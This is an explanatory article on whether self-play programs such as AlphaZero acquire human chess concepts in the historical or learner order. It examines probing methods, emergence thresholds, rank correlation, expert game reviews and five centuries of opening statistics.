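# Do superhuman AI systems learn human concepts in the order people found them?

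## What it means to learn concepts in the human order

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules and a very large number of games against itself. It studied no human games, and it became stronger than any human player at all three. People had spent centuries working out their own concepts for these games, such as material (the total worth of each side's pieces) and king safety. A concept here is a property of a position, a number or a text that someone can define and check. Because a program like AlphaZero starts from random play, researchers can save copies of it as it trains, search each copy for human concepts, and check whether the concepts appear in the order people found them.

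Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, have a practical reason to ask whether networks learn concepts in the human order. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out that people will struggle to follow any faithful explanation of what strong networks do if the networks' internals bear no resemblance to human concepts. Their study, the central one on the subject, found many human chess concepts in the network, but the network's learning did not repeat human history. They also wondered whether a game has a "natural progression of knowledge" or whether the path is partly luck. An overseer who finds an advanced concept in a network can safely assume that the elementary ones are there too only if the subject fixes the path.

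### Historical order, learner order and training order

"The human order" can mean the historical order, in which people first discovered or adopted the concepts, or the learner order, in which beginners pick them up, usually because teachers present them in that order. A study can compare either one with the training order, in which the concepts appear in a network as it trains.

It is tempting to treat the two human orders as one. Herbert Spencer did so in 1861, when he argued that if humanity had mastered its kinds of knowledge in some order, every child would have an aptitude for learning them in the same order. Biologists had a matching theory, that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors, and they gave it up in the twentieth century. Chess suggests caution about Spencer's version as well. A beginner hears in the first lessons that a pawn counts for one point, a knight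 or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. Those numbers are much younger than the game. The earliest game in the database that McGrath and colleagues used dates from 1475, and it took until the eighteenth century for a group of Italian writers to derive the standard values. In 1749 François-André Philidor published the first book to treat chess strategy in detail, including the structure of pawns, which a modern course leaves for later. So a first-lesson idea and a later-chapter idea entered the written record at roughly the same time. (Players surely knew long before that a queen was worth more than a knight. That is part of the difficulty with historical order: what survives is books and moves.)

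Most published comparisons use the order in which individuals learn concepts, even when the discussion is about history. McGrath and colleagues report that material is the first concept to matter in AlphaZero's evaluations, and they call this "consistent with initial human learning", which compares AlphaZero with beginners. Their historical evidence covers the opening moves that players have chosen since the fifteenth century. Neither result shows whether AlphaZero learned concepts in the order people discovered them.

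Other studies compare AI systems with individual learners instead of with history. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain across a board of hexagons, and looked for patterns that new players learn. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) compared language models with children between 18 months and six years old. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), a robot model learned small numbers before large ones, as children do, whatever order the examples came in. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) equates two passes through a vision model's training data with one year of human life, and reports a correlation of 0.50 between the model's accuracy curve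 and the human one. That correlation is weak evidence about order, because any two curves that rise with practice will correlate to some degree.

### How a self-play program trains

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. In the AlphaZero version that McGrath and colleagues studied, the input is a chess position and the seven positions before it, coded as numbers. Twenty layers transform this input one after another. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, which are the only input to the next layer. The network has two final outputs. The policy prior gives a probability to each possible move before any search, and the value function estimates who will win.

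AlphaZero chooses each move using a search that builds a tree of possible continuations, so it does not always play the move with the highest prior. Each simulation follows moves that have a high prior or have turned out well so far, until it reaches a new position. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search uses this value to update its estimates for the moves that led there. In training, the program ran 800 simulations before each move and favoured the moves that the search had visited most.

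The search usually picks better moves than the network alone would, so the network can learn from it. Training begins with random weights, so the first games are nonsense. Each training step takes a batch of 4,096 positions from recent games and adjusts the weights slightly, moving the policy prior toward the search's probabilities and the value function toward the actual result. The updated network then plays new and somewhat better games. Researchers call this loop self-play. McGrath and colleagues ran it for a million steps and saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps.

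Weights, activations and checkpoints mean the same thing in language models as in self-play networks, but the training data differs. A language model learns to predict human writing, so any human concept in it may have come directly from that text. Self-play networks are the cleaner test because any human concepts in them can't have come from human writing.

### What a linear probe measures

To find a concept in a network, researchers mostly use a linear probe, a tool that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Take the concept "the player to move can capture the opponent's queen". The researcher collects many positions and labels each one yes or no, then runs them through a checkpoint whose weights no longer change and records the activations z at one layer. The probe is a weighted sum of those activations,

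ĉ = w · z + b,

and the researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b so that ĉ matches the labels as closely as possible. (For a yes-or-no concept a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.) What counts is how well the probe then does on positions that played no part in the fitting. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes on up to 100,000 positions, tested them on fresh ones, and repeated this for each concept at every layer and at many checkpoints. The positions and the fitting procedure stayed the same throughout, so a rise in the score from one checkpoint to the next had to come from a change in the network.

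The probe is a simple weighted sum because the position of the pieces already determines whether the queen can be captured, and no layer can add information that the input lacks. A complicated enough probe could work out the answer itself, so its success would be little evidence about the network. A weighted sum can't work out much, so when it succeeds, the network has probably already computed the answer.

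Even so, a raw probe score needs a control. Lovering and colleagues used one fixed rule to move every cell of their Hex boards to a new place, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns. They trained a second probe on the scrambled boards and counted only how much more accurate the first probe was. A low score doesn't prove that a concept is absent, because a network may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether information is present from whether it is linearly readable.

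More seriously, a successful probe shows only that the information is readable. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the probe is trained separately from the network, so its success doesn't show whether the network's own output depends on what the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense was useless for the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' activations with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word representations that the models started with. In models trained on the ordinary task, starting from random representations instead lowered accuracy on tense to between 60 and 63 percent.

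What a probe can read from a network and what the network uses can differ in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both cases in image networks that count objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations for the parts of the image that held the objects, but swapping those activations hardly changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap did change the answer, though a probe could barely read the count there. Some readable features do affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the features that a probe shared with the model flipped the model's output far more often than removing features that only the probe relied on.

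McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Lovering and colleagues went further with behavioural tests, using board positions in which the program wins only if it plays the moves the concept calls for. These tests show that the program can act on a concept, but not that the activations a probe reads produce the moves. A training order based only on probes therefore shows the order in which concepts become readable in the activations.

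### Dating a concept and comparing two orders

To put concepts in order using scores that rise over training, researchers need to assign each concept a time. They usually use its emergence time, which is the first checkpoint at which the concept's score passes a set threshold.

The choice of threshold can change which concept appears to emerge first. Suppose the score for one concept rises quickly to 0.6 and stays there, while another climbs slowly to 0.9. The fast concept emerges first if the threshold is 0.5, but never emerges if it is 0.8. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the type of threshold mattered for 91 small language tasks. Under a fixed accuracy threshold, different language models acquired the tasks in much the same order. The agreement dropped substantially when the researchers used a relative threshold, counting a task as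 acquired once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They suggest this is probably because a weak model soon gets close to its own low best score. Evanson and colleagues rank skills by a relative threshold, 90 percent of final accuracy, so their order is not directly comparable with that of Liu and colleagues.

The measure used also affects when a concept counts as learned. In Hex, the program began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probe results improved, and the network with search passed those tests before the network alone. Lovering and colleagues also saw no obvious order among the concepts. Simple and complex ones developed at the same time. When the curves rise together like this, a little noise can change which concept appears to come first. Historical dates are no more certain, since a historian can date a concept by its first appearance in print or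 by its general adoption, which may be decades apart.

Once each concept has a place in two orders, Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ or rho, measures how far the orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of concepts, d is the difference between a concept's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values scattered around 0. The formula assumes no ties, but several concepts often pass the threshold at the same checkpoint. In that case, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and rho is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

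Suppose people found five concepts in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a machine learns B, C, D and E in that same order but learns A last.

| Concept | Human rank | Machine rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. The two orders therefore have no rank correlation, although only one concept moved and the other four kept their sequence. In Go, for example, beginners meet the ladder, a capturing sequence, early, but systems trained by self-play learn it late. One displaced concept lowers ρ less in a longer list. When the first of n concepts moves to the end and the rest stay in sequence, ρ is 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is 0.71 for twenty concepts and 0.93 for 91. So with only a few concepts, the two orders themselves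 are more informative than the coefficient.

A high rho can also mislead, because some concepts can't come before others. A sacrifice in chess means giving up material for some other advantage, so no learner, human or machine, can have the full concept of a sacrifice without some grasp of material. If humans and a machine both learn material first, that is no evidence of a shared path. Rho should therefore be compared with its values across the orders that respect such prerequisites, rather than across all possible orders. Suppose that A in the example is a prerequisite for the other four concepts. Only 24 of the 120 possible orders begin with A, and their average rho with the human order is 0.5, compared with 0 for all 120. If a machine departs from the human order only by swapping two neighbours among the last four concepts, its rho is 0.9. A random shuffle of all five concepts does at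 least that well about 4 percent of the time, which makes the result look significant, but a random order that begins with A does so about 17 percent of the time, which does not.

Evanson and colleagues found that 46 of 48 language models acquired three grammatical skills (simple sentences, questions and relative clauses) in the same order as children. To calculate how likely this would be if the order were random, they set the chance of a match at one in six for each model, because three skills have six possible orders, and multiplied over the 46 to get a probability of about 10⁻³⁶. But if a learner needs simple sentences before either of the other two skills, only two orders are possible and the chance is one in two. The 48 models also shared a design and a training text and differed only in their random starting points, so they would probably follow the same order as each other, whether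 or not it matched the children's. The chance that one shared order would match the children's is at least one in six.

This comparison requires knowing which concepts are prerequisites for others, and that is harder than it sounds. Liu and colleagues built some of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, so the combined tasks were designed to depend on their parts. In 19 of the 76 cases they checked, the combined task emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both.

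## AlphaZero: which chess concepts appear in the network, and when

Chess suits this kind of study because programmers have already written much of its theory as formulas. Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, scores a position by adding up hand-written terms for features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. McGrath and colleagues used 93 of these terms as concepts. These fall under 13 headings, with separate versions for each side and for the middlegame and endgame. They added 116 concepts of their own, most of them narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once, whether a pawn has no enemy pawn left to stop it, and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move.

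This study defines each concept as a formula, and its formula for "king safety" is the one Stockfish's programmers wrote. It depends on the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the pawns sheltering it, and a few penalties. No grandmaster judges king safety in quite that way. When a probe for king safety scores badly, the network may lack the concept, or it may weigh the same factors differently from Stockfish.

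### What the probes could read, and from when

The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For yes-or-no concepts the researchers used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so that a probe that always answered "no" would gain nothing. They also made the probes sparse. Instead of choosing the weights w only to keep the errors small, they minimised

(1/N) Σ(ĉ − c)² + λ Σ|w|,

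where c is the concept's true value in each of N positions, ĉ is the probe's estimate, and λ sets the price of large weights. The penalty drives most of the weights to zero, so a probe has to manage with a small part of a layer's activations and has less room to construct the concept itself. For concepts with numerical values the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

with c̄ for the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers rescaled the accuracy on yes-or-no concepts in the same way, so that guessing earns 0.

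Three controls check whether a probe can succeed even when the network hasn't learned the concept. A probe on the raw input measures how much of a concept can be read directly from the board, and a probe on the untrained network measures how much random layers add. A probe for random numbers, which should fail, scored zero everywhere. Scores on the raw input and the untrained network were also low for many concepts. A second training run from a different random start produced very similar results.

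Probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, from AlphaZero's network during the first 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onward, a probe at the tenth of the twenty layers had an r² above 0.75, which levelled off at around 128,000 steps. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at about 32,000 steps, in the period when AlphaZero's opening moves changed fastest. But the step counts in the results tend to double (2,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000), and if the dates come from checkpoints at those steps, two concepts learned thousands of steps apart could easily be given the same date.

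A sparse probe could read each side's piece count from the raw input at any time, but it could read the difference in material between the two sides only after training. That difference is also a weighted sum of the input, the total value of one's own pieces minus the total value of the enemy's, so a probe without the sparsity penalty could compute it directly from the board. Training produced a compact version of the difference that a sparse probe could detect, and a different penalty strength (λ) might well have changed when the difference seemed to appear.

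Using human games also has a drawback. The early network had trained on nearly random games, so positions from competent human play would have been very different from its training data. A concept could have become readable in positions from the network's own games before it became readable in the human ones.

Concepts that involve threats became easier to read from the network over the first several layers. This is partly because each step of the network's computation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to follow a bishop across the board. The score for "the opponent threatens checkmate in one" kept rising through all twenty layers. To detect such a threat, the network has to compute at least one of the opponent's possible moves and its result.

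Some concepts never became readable. Probes scored low, even at their best, on the number of a side's pawns that stand on the same colour of square as its bishop, which chess teachers emphasise because such pawns block the bishop. Scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Most of the poor scores were for concepts involving pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect the sparsity penalty is responsible, since there are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece and a probe may need many weights to cover them. These failures are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks the concepts.

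Other concepts became readable and then faded, both across layers and over training. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, imbalance (a comparison of the types of pieces each side has) and Stockfish's material score peaked in an early layer and dropped steeply in later ones. The network may use such information and then discard it, or it may re-encode it in a form that can't be read with a weighted sum. During training, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps, and the threats score also rose and then fell as AlphaZero grew stronger. An emergence time would not show this later decline, in which AlphaZero moves away from the human formula as it improves.

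For most concepts, the scores stopped rising by about the tenth layer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the remaining layers either select moves or compute something outside their list of concepts. They also looked for patterns without using the list, by splitting each layer's activations into 36 recurring components. Some were easy to interpret, such as a count of how many enemy pieces can reach each square, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. The training order from this study therefore covers only concepts that people had already named, and mostly describes the first half of the network.

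A probe can also score well by detecting some other property of the position that nearly always accompanies the concept. New test positions won't reveal the mistake, because the two occur together there as well. The usual remedy is to change only the concept and keep everything else the same, but this is often impossible in chess. For example, if a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, which changes a second concept.

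### Which concepts the evaluations follow

Readable concepts need not affect what the network does, so the researchers also compared concepts with the value function, AlphaZero's estimate of who will win. They looked for the weights that best reproduce this estimate v from a list of concept values:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b).

The tanh function maps the sum to a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The researchers refitted the weights at each checkpoint. AlphaZero's evaluations closely follow a concept with a large weight when the other concepts on the list stay fixed.

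When the list contains only the differences in piece counts, the weights are piece values in units of one pawn. They approached the conventional values after about 128,000 training steps. This is the study's clearest case of a self-taught system arriving at a human formula. There is still no single date at which the network learned "material", because its evaluations depended on material long before the relative values of the pieces were right.

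A second list contained six broader Stockfish concepts, scaled so that their weights were comparable. In the 2021 preprint, material appeared first, from about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how many squares the pieces attack) followed from about 32,000, and space (safe squares behind the centre) appeared late, with a low weight. The order was different in the 2022 journal version, which repeated the analysis over three training runs with confidence intervals.

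| Concept | 2021 preprint | 2022 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Material | In use from 16,000 steps | Weight differs from zero from 2,000 |
| Space | Late, with a low weight | Weight differs from zero from 2,000 |
| King safety, threats, mobility | In use from 32,000 | Weights differ from zero only after 8,000 and grow substantially from 32,000 |
| Imbalance | Negligible | Small weight at 32,000, then back to about zero |

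The rank correlation between the two versions of the study is exactly 0 if we exclude imbalance, rank the other five concepts by these dates with ties sharing a rank, and put space last in the preprint's order. Most of the disagreement comes from the criterion, since a weight can be reliably different from zero long before it is large enough to matter. Space is the concept whose place in the training order changes, depending on whether "learned" means that the weight is reliably different from zero or that it is large enough to matter.

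In both versions, material does come before king safety, threats and mobility. Beginners also learn material first, but this is weak evidence that AlphaZero and people learn concepts in the same order. The three later concepts appear together, so we can only compare which of the four came first, and a random order would put material first one time in four.

The weights also need to be interpreted with caution. Concepts such as mobility and space overlap, and when both are on the list, the fit can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. A weight also doesn't prove that the network computes the concept on its way to an evaluation. Imbalance is the clearest case because two methods agree on it. Probes can detect it in early layers but not in the last one, and it hardly helps predict the evaluations. Threats also fade in the later layers but still help predict the evaluations,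 so fading alone doesn't mean that a concept has no influence.

Stockfish's formulas can also differ from AlphaZero's evaluations because the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst errors of their probe for Stockfish's total score and found 12 positions where the probe was much too favourable to White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture like that because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture, and the probe's errors reflect this difference.

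### Kramnik reads the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, reviewed games between checkpoints of one training run, 100 for each pairing. Before seeing any of the probing results, he described how the stronger version differed from the weaker. He could tell which version was stronger from who won the games.

The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. Kramnik found this pair the simplest to tell apart: the earlier version had only a crude idea of what pieces are worth, entered bad exchanges and lost on material. Against the version at 32,000, the one at 64,000 won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. Here he saw the main difference in king safety. The weaker version underestimated attacks on its own king, especially when the attacker had given up material for them, and overestimated its own attacks. King safety came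 up again between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, where the later version was much better at telling which attacks would work. It could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. (The journal version gives this last match as 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which makes 80 games and not 100.)

Kramnik's reading matches the value-function weights quite well, with material settled by about 32,000 steps and king safety growing after that. By his account, understanding of king safety also kept improving long after the concept had become readable, which the weights can't show. But this is one expert's account of one training run. Kramnik also remarked that the version at 64,000 steps seemed somewhat stronger in every respect, so he may have singled out king safety because failed attacks decide games so visibly.

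### Did tactics come before positional play?

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill before positional skill. Tactics are short forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, while positional play aims at small advantages that matter many moves later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the search may explain this order. An untrained network spreads its probabilities over all moves, so the search covers many continuations and can't follow any of them far. As the network learns to give bad moves low probability, the search reaches deeper, and only then can it evaluate plans with distant results.

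To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten sharp, tactical openings and ten quiet, positional ones. Successive checkpoints played each other 100 times from each opening, at about one second a move. The reasoning was that if tactics come first, the later checkpoint should have a larger advantage in the tactical openings.

The results are in Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess. A player whose average score is s, counting a draw as half a win, is 400 · log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) points ahead of the opponent. The preprint gives no margins of error, but they can be calculated from the shares of wins (W) and draws (D). The variance of a single game's score is W + D/4 − s². Dividing this by 1,000, the number of games, then taking the square root and converting to Elo gives the last column.

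| Match | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 v 32,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 | 14 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 | 12 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 | 9 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 | 7 |

In the earlier match, the tactical gap is 22 points larger than the positional gap, with a standard error of about 18. A difference that large would occur by chance more than 20 percent of the time. In the later match, the difference is 29 points with a standard error of about 11.5, which would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

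That calculation treats all 1,000 games in a set as independent, but they aren't, because they start from only ten openings. If the stronger version's true score varied between openings with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the later difference would also fall below two standard errors. Openings probably differ by at least that much.

A more serious problem with using the Elo gap is that quiet openings produce more draws, which shrink the gap. Counting wins per loss instead reverses the result and shows greater improvement in positional play. In the earlier match, the stronger version won 20 games for each loss in the tactical openings and 64 in the positional ones. In the later match, the figures were about 4 and 10.

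Even a solid difference in Elo would not quite establish the order in which AlphaZero learned these skills. If it had learned tactics first and then positional play, the tactical advantage should have shrunk or reversed in the later match, but it did neither. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence and leave it out of the main text of the journal version. Kramnik's impression may still be right, but the match results don't confirm it.

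### Look-ahead and the late layers of newer networks

Later researchers have mostly studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. Its recent networks are transformers, the design behind language models, and they keep separate activations for each of the 64 squares. These researchers studied fully trained networks, so their results don't show when concepts emerge during training, but they do bear on how to interpret the times measured for AlphaZero.

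One weakness of the AlphaZero study was its ready-made list of concepts. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked without such a list. For each part of Leela's network, they trained a substitute made of many units, only a few of which are active at a time, and afterwards worked out what each unit responds to. Then they checked their interpretations against written rules. One unit responds only to enemy knights, and its rule held in every case. Tactical units fit less well. For a unit that they labelled as a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen, the rule was true in 71.5 percent of the cases where the unit was active, but the unit was active in only 11.6 percent of the cases where the rule was true. Lin and colleagues attribute such low figures to splitting, in which the network divides what people treat as one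 concept among several narrower units. If so, a single emergence time for the human concept may average over several things that the network learned separately. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have.

The list also consisted almost entirely of facts about the current position. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that Leela's network also computes future moves, without any search. They took a position with one winning line, altered it slightly, and copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the original. If this lowered the probability of the winning move, the network had been using the information stored at that square. The squares that mattered most included the one the player would move a piece to on the following turn, after the opponent's reply.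 Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the effect to the seventh move of a line, counting both sides' moves, though by then it was weak. When two lines were about equally good, interfering with the squares of one often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz can't say whether this is planning or very refined pattern matching. Either way, it goes beyond the one-move look-ahead that McGrath and colleagues inferred from mate threats, and no one would have known to look for it from a list of static concepts.

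Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) also found that concepts fade in later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they probed a transformer for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. Their best probes were right about 80 to 85 percent of the time in early layers, and typically 50 to 65 percent by the fifteenth of 18 layers. They interpret the drop as a drift toward "alien representations", but their set of labelled positions is too small to support such a broad conclusion well. McGrath and colleagues' explanation for AlphaZero, that later layers discard or re-encode what earlier ones have finished with, fits the drop equally well. A more flexible probe might have detected re-encoded concepts, but theirs did worse than the simple ones on all six, which suggests that it had too little training data. The network was also trained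 on Stockfish's evaluations rather than through self-play, so its human concepts may have come from Stockfish.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give a more specific account of what late layers do. They passed the activations of each of Leela's layers through the network's final stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. On some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the full network chose a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, 87 percent of which involve a sacrifice. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. But when the researchers measured how each layer's preferred moves would change Stockfish 8's concepts, they found that late layers shift from threatening the opponent toward protecting their own king. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction recovered 71.7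 percent of the forgotten puzzles. So, at least in Leela, human concepts can describe some of what happens after those concepts peak.

In one puzzle from the same study, the top-ranked move changes from simple captures in the early layers to checks in the middle ones and finally to a subtle knight sacrifice. The playing strength of successive layers rises from about 350 Elo to about 2,270. All of this happens in a single pass through a trained network. The order in which the network computes things may differ from the order in which it learned them, so the resemblance to a beginner becoming a master could be misleading.

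### Weak play with the concepts intact

The Maia networks learn to predict human players' moves and take the player's rating as an input, so the same network can play like a novice or an expert. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether Maia-2 plays badly at its novice setting because it lacks the relevant concepts. They chose positions in which the lowest setting blunders and higher settings find the best move, and trained probes for 172 concepts at 11 skill settings. The probes' average accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly changed from the lowest setting to the highest.

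They then left the rest of the network alone and retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. When they trained this layer only on activations from the highest setting, it still reached 80.0 percent at the lowest. So the information needed for the better move was present while the network was blundering. (The 172 concepts are all facts one can check on the current board. Plans over several moves might behave differently.)

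In a related experiment, Litman (2026, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*) switched off the parts of Maia-3 that pass information between squares, one at a time, and measured how much each affected a given move. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2,500, the average depth of the parts that mattered increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. The weights never changed, so the layer at which a network handles a concept can change with the input.

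Maia's skill settings differ from stages of training, because a network on its novice setting has already learned from experts' games, while an AlphaZero checkpoint at 16,000 steps has learned only from its own poor games. Even so, the work on Maia suggests that AlphaZero's bad moves may not show that it lacks a concept. The version that Kramnik saw misjudge exchanges at 16,000 steps may have lacked a usable concept of material, or its activations may already have held one that its outputs did not yet use. The value-function weights only partly support the first explanation, because they too describe outputs. Retraining only the final layers of that checkpoint, as Jiao and colleagues did with Maia-2, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

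## Chess openings: five centuries of human play and a million training steps

The chess evidence so far shows the order in which AlphaZero learned concepts, but nobody recorded when human players first learned concepts such as king safety. Many old games survive with dates, though, so the one direct comparison with human history uses opening moves. McGrath and colleagues argue that a player's choice of opening depends on how much they implicitly value things like space, material, king safety and mobility, and that changes in openings have therefore reflected advances in understanding. They compared five centuries of games from the ChessBase archive with the policy priors of successive AlphaZero checkpoints, and concluded that the program "does not precisely recapitulate human history".

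McGrath and colleagues had only 135 human games from 1400 to 1800, 1,175 from 1800 to 1850, and 9,615 from 1850 to 1900. After that they used about 10,000 games a decade. For comparison, they trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting weights, which researchers call seeds.

### Two curves from opposite ends

White has 20 possible first moves. The most popular are 1.e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares, and 1.d4, which does the same with the queen's pawn. To measure how widely players or networks spread their choices, the researchers used entropy, in bits:

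H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each move. If everyone plays the same move, H is 0. If all 20 moves are equally common, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32. The number 2^H is easier to picture: it is how many equally popular moves would give the same entropy.

| First moves | Entropy (bits) | Equally popular moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
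| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three seeds | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |

The early human figure is what would result if 94 percent of games began with 1.e4 and the rest, about eight games in a sample of 135, with a single alternative. Over the following centuries people added 1.d4 and then the more flexible 1.c4 and 1.Nf3. AlphaZero started with every opening move and dropped most of them. Andrei Kapishnikov, one of the study's lead authors, told ChessBase, the company behind the archive, that AlphaZero's picture is "flipped" compared with the human one.

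The starting points almost guarantee this result. With only 20 possible first moves, entropy can't exceed 4.32 bits. Random weights put an untrained network at that maximum, so anything it learns about first moves must lower its entropy. The early human figure is close to the minimum, so it had little room to fall. McGrath and colleagues call the reason for the difference unclear, but they mention one possibility along these lines, which is that the archive holds the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner. Human beginners try silly first moves too, but their games are rarely archived. A fairer comparison would start AlphaZero's curve at the checkpoint where it first plays as well as the earliest recorded players.

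The final levels are more informative, though not directly comparable. AlphaZero ends up with about twice as many openings as people, but its figure comes from the prior, before any search, while the human figure counts moves that people played. AlphaZero's training games are also quick, with added randomness that makes the search try moves it would otherwise skip, so a network that learns from those searches probably keeps some weight on poor moves. McGrath and colleagues give the same reason for not reading much into the prior's late shift toward 1.d4.

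The human figure also pools thousands of players. If half of them always opened with 1.e4 and half with 1.d4, the pool would have an entropy of 1 bit even though each player's was 0. Human entropy could therefore have risen because players came to differ more from one another, without anyone's own repertoire getting wider. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) calculates entropy separately for each player, from beginners to grandmasters, using fast games from the website Lichess. Figures like these would be more comparable to a single network's. Using them would widen the final gap, since the players' average entropy can't exceed the pool's, but removing the noise from AlphaZero's prior would narrow it. We can't tell from the published totals which correction is bigger.

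The small number of early games explains little of the gap between 0.33 and 1.87 bits. Small samples tend to understate entropy because they miss rare moves, but the shortfall is roughly (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for k possible moves and N games, or 0.10 bits for 20 moves and 135 games. Selection is harder to rule out. According to *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016), people before the 1950s recorded and saved only the interesting games, and for much of that time an interesting game meant a sharp attack, which usually began with 1.e4.

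Early writers also knew more openings than the recorded games suggest. The Göttingen manuscript, dated between 1471 and 1505, includes games that begin with 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.f4, and Luis Ramírez de Lucena analysed eleven openings in a book from about 1497. People had therefore found these first moves, even though they are nearly absent from the next three centuries of recorded games. The 0.33 bits measure what people chose to play, or which games someone saved, rather than what players knew.

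### The burst between 25,000 and 60,000 steps

AlphaZero's prior over first moves stayed roughly uniform for the first 25,000 training steps. Then 1.e4 and 1.d4 rose together within about 30,000 steps, with most of the rise in 1.e4 taking place over 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of training. The network's second moves changed just as fast. After 1.e4 e5, where both sides advance the king's pawn, 2.d4 and the knight move 2.Nf3 both rose, then 2.d4 fell almost as quickly as it had risen.

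People have long favored four of Black's 20 possible replies to 1.e4 (1...e5, 1...c5, 1...e6 and 1...c6). The untrained network gave these four moves a combined 20 percent of its prior, the share they would get if all 20 moves were equally likely. By about 60,000 training steps, their share had risen to 80 percent. Even if the network spread its weight evenly among these four moves and evenly among the other 16, the entropy of its reply would have fallen from 4.32 to 3.12 bits.

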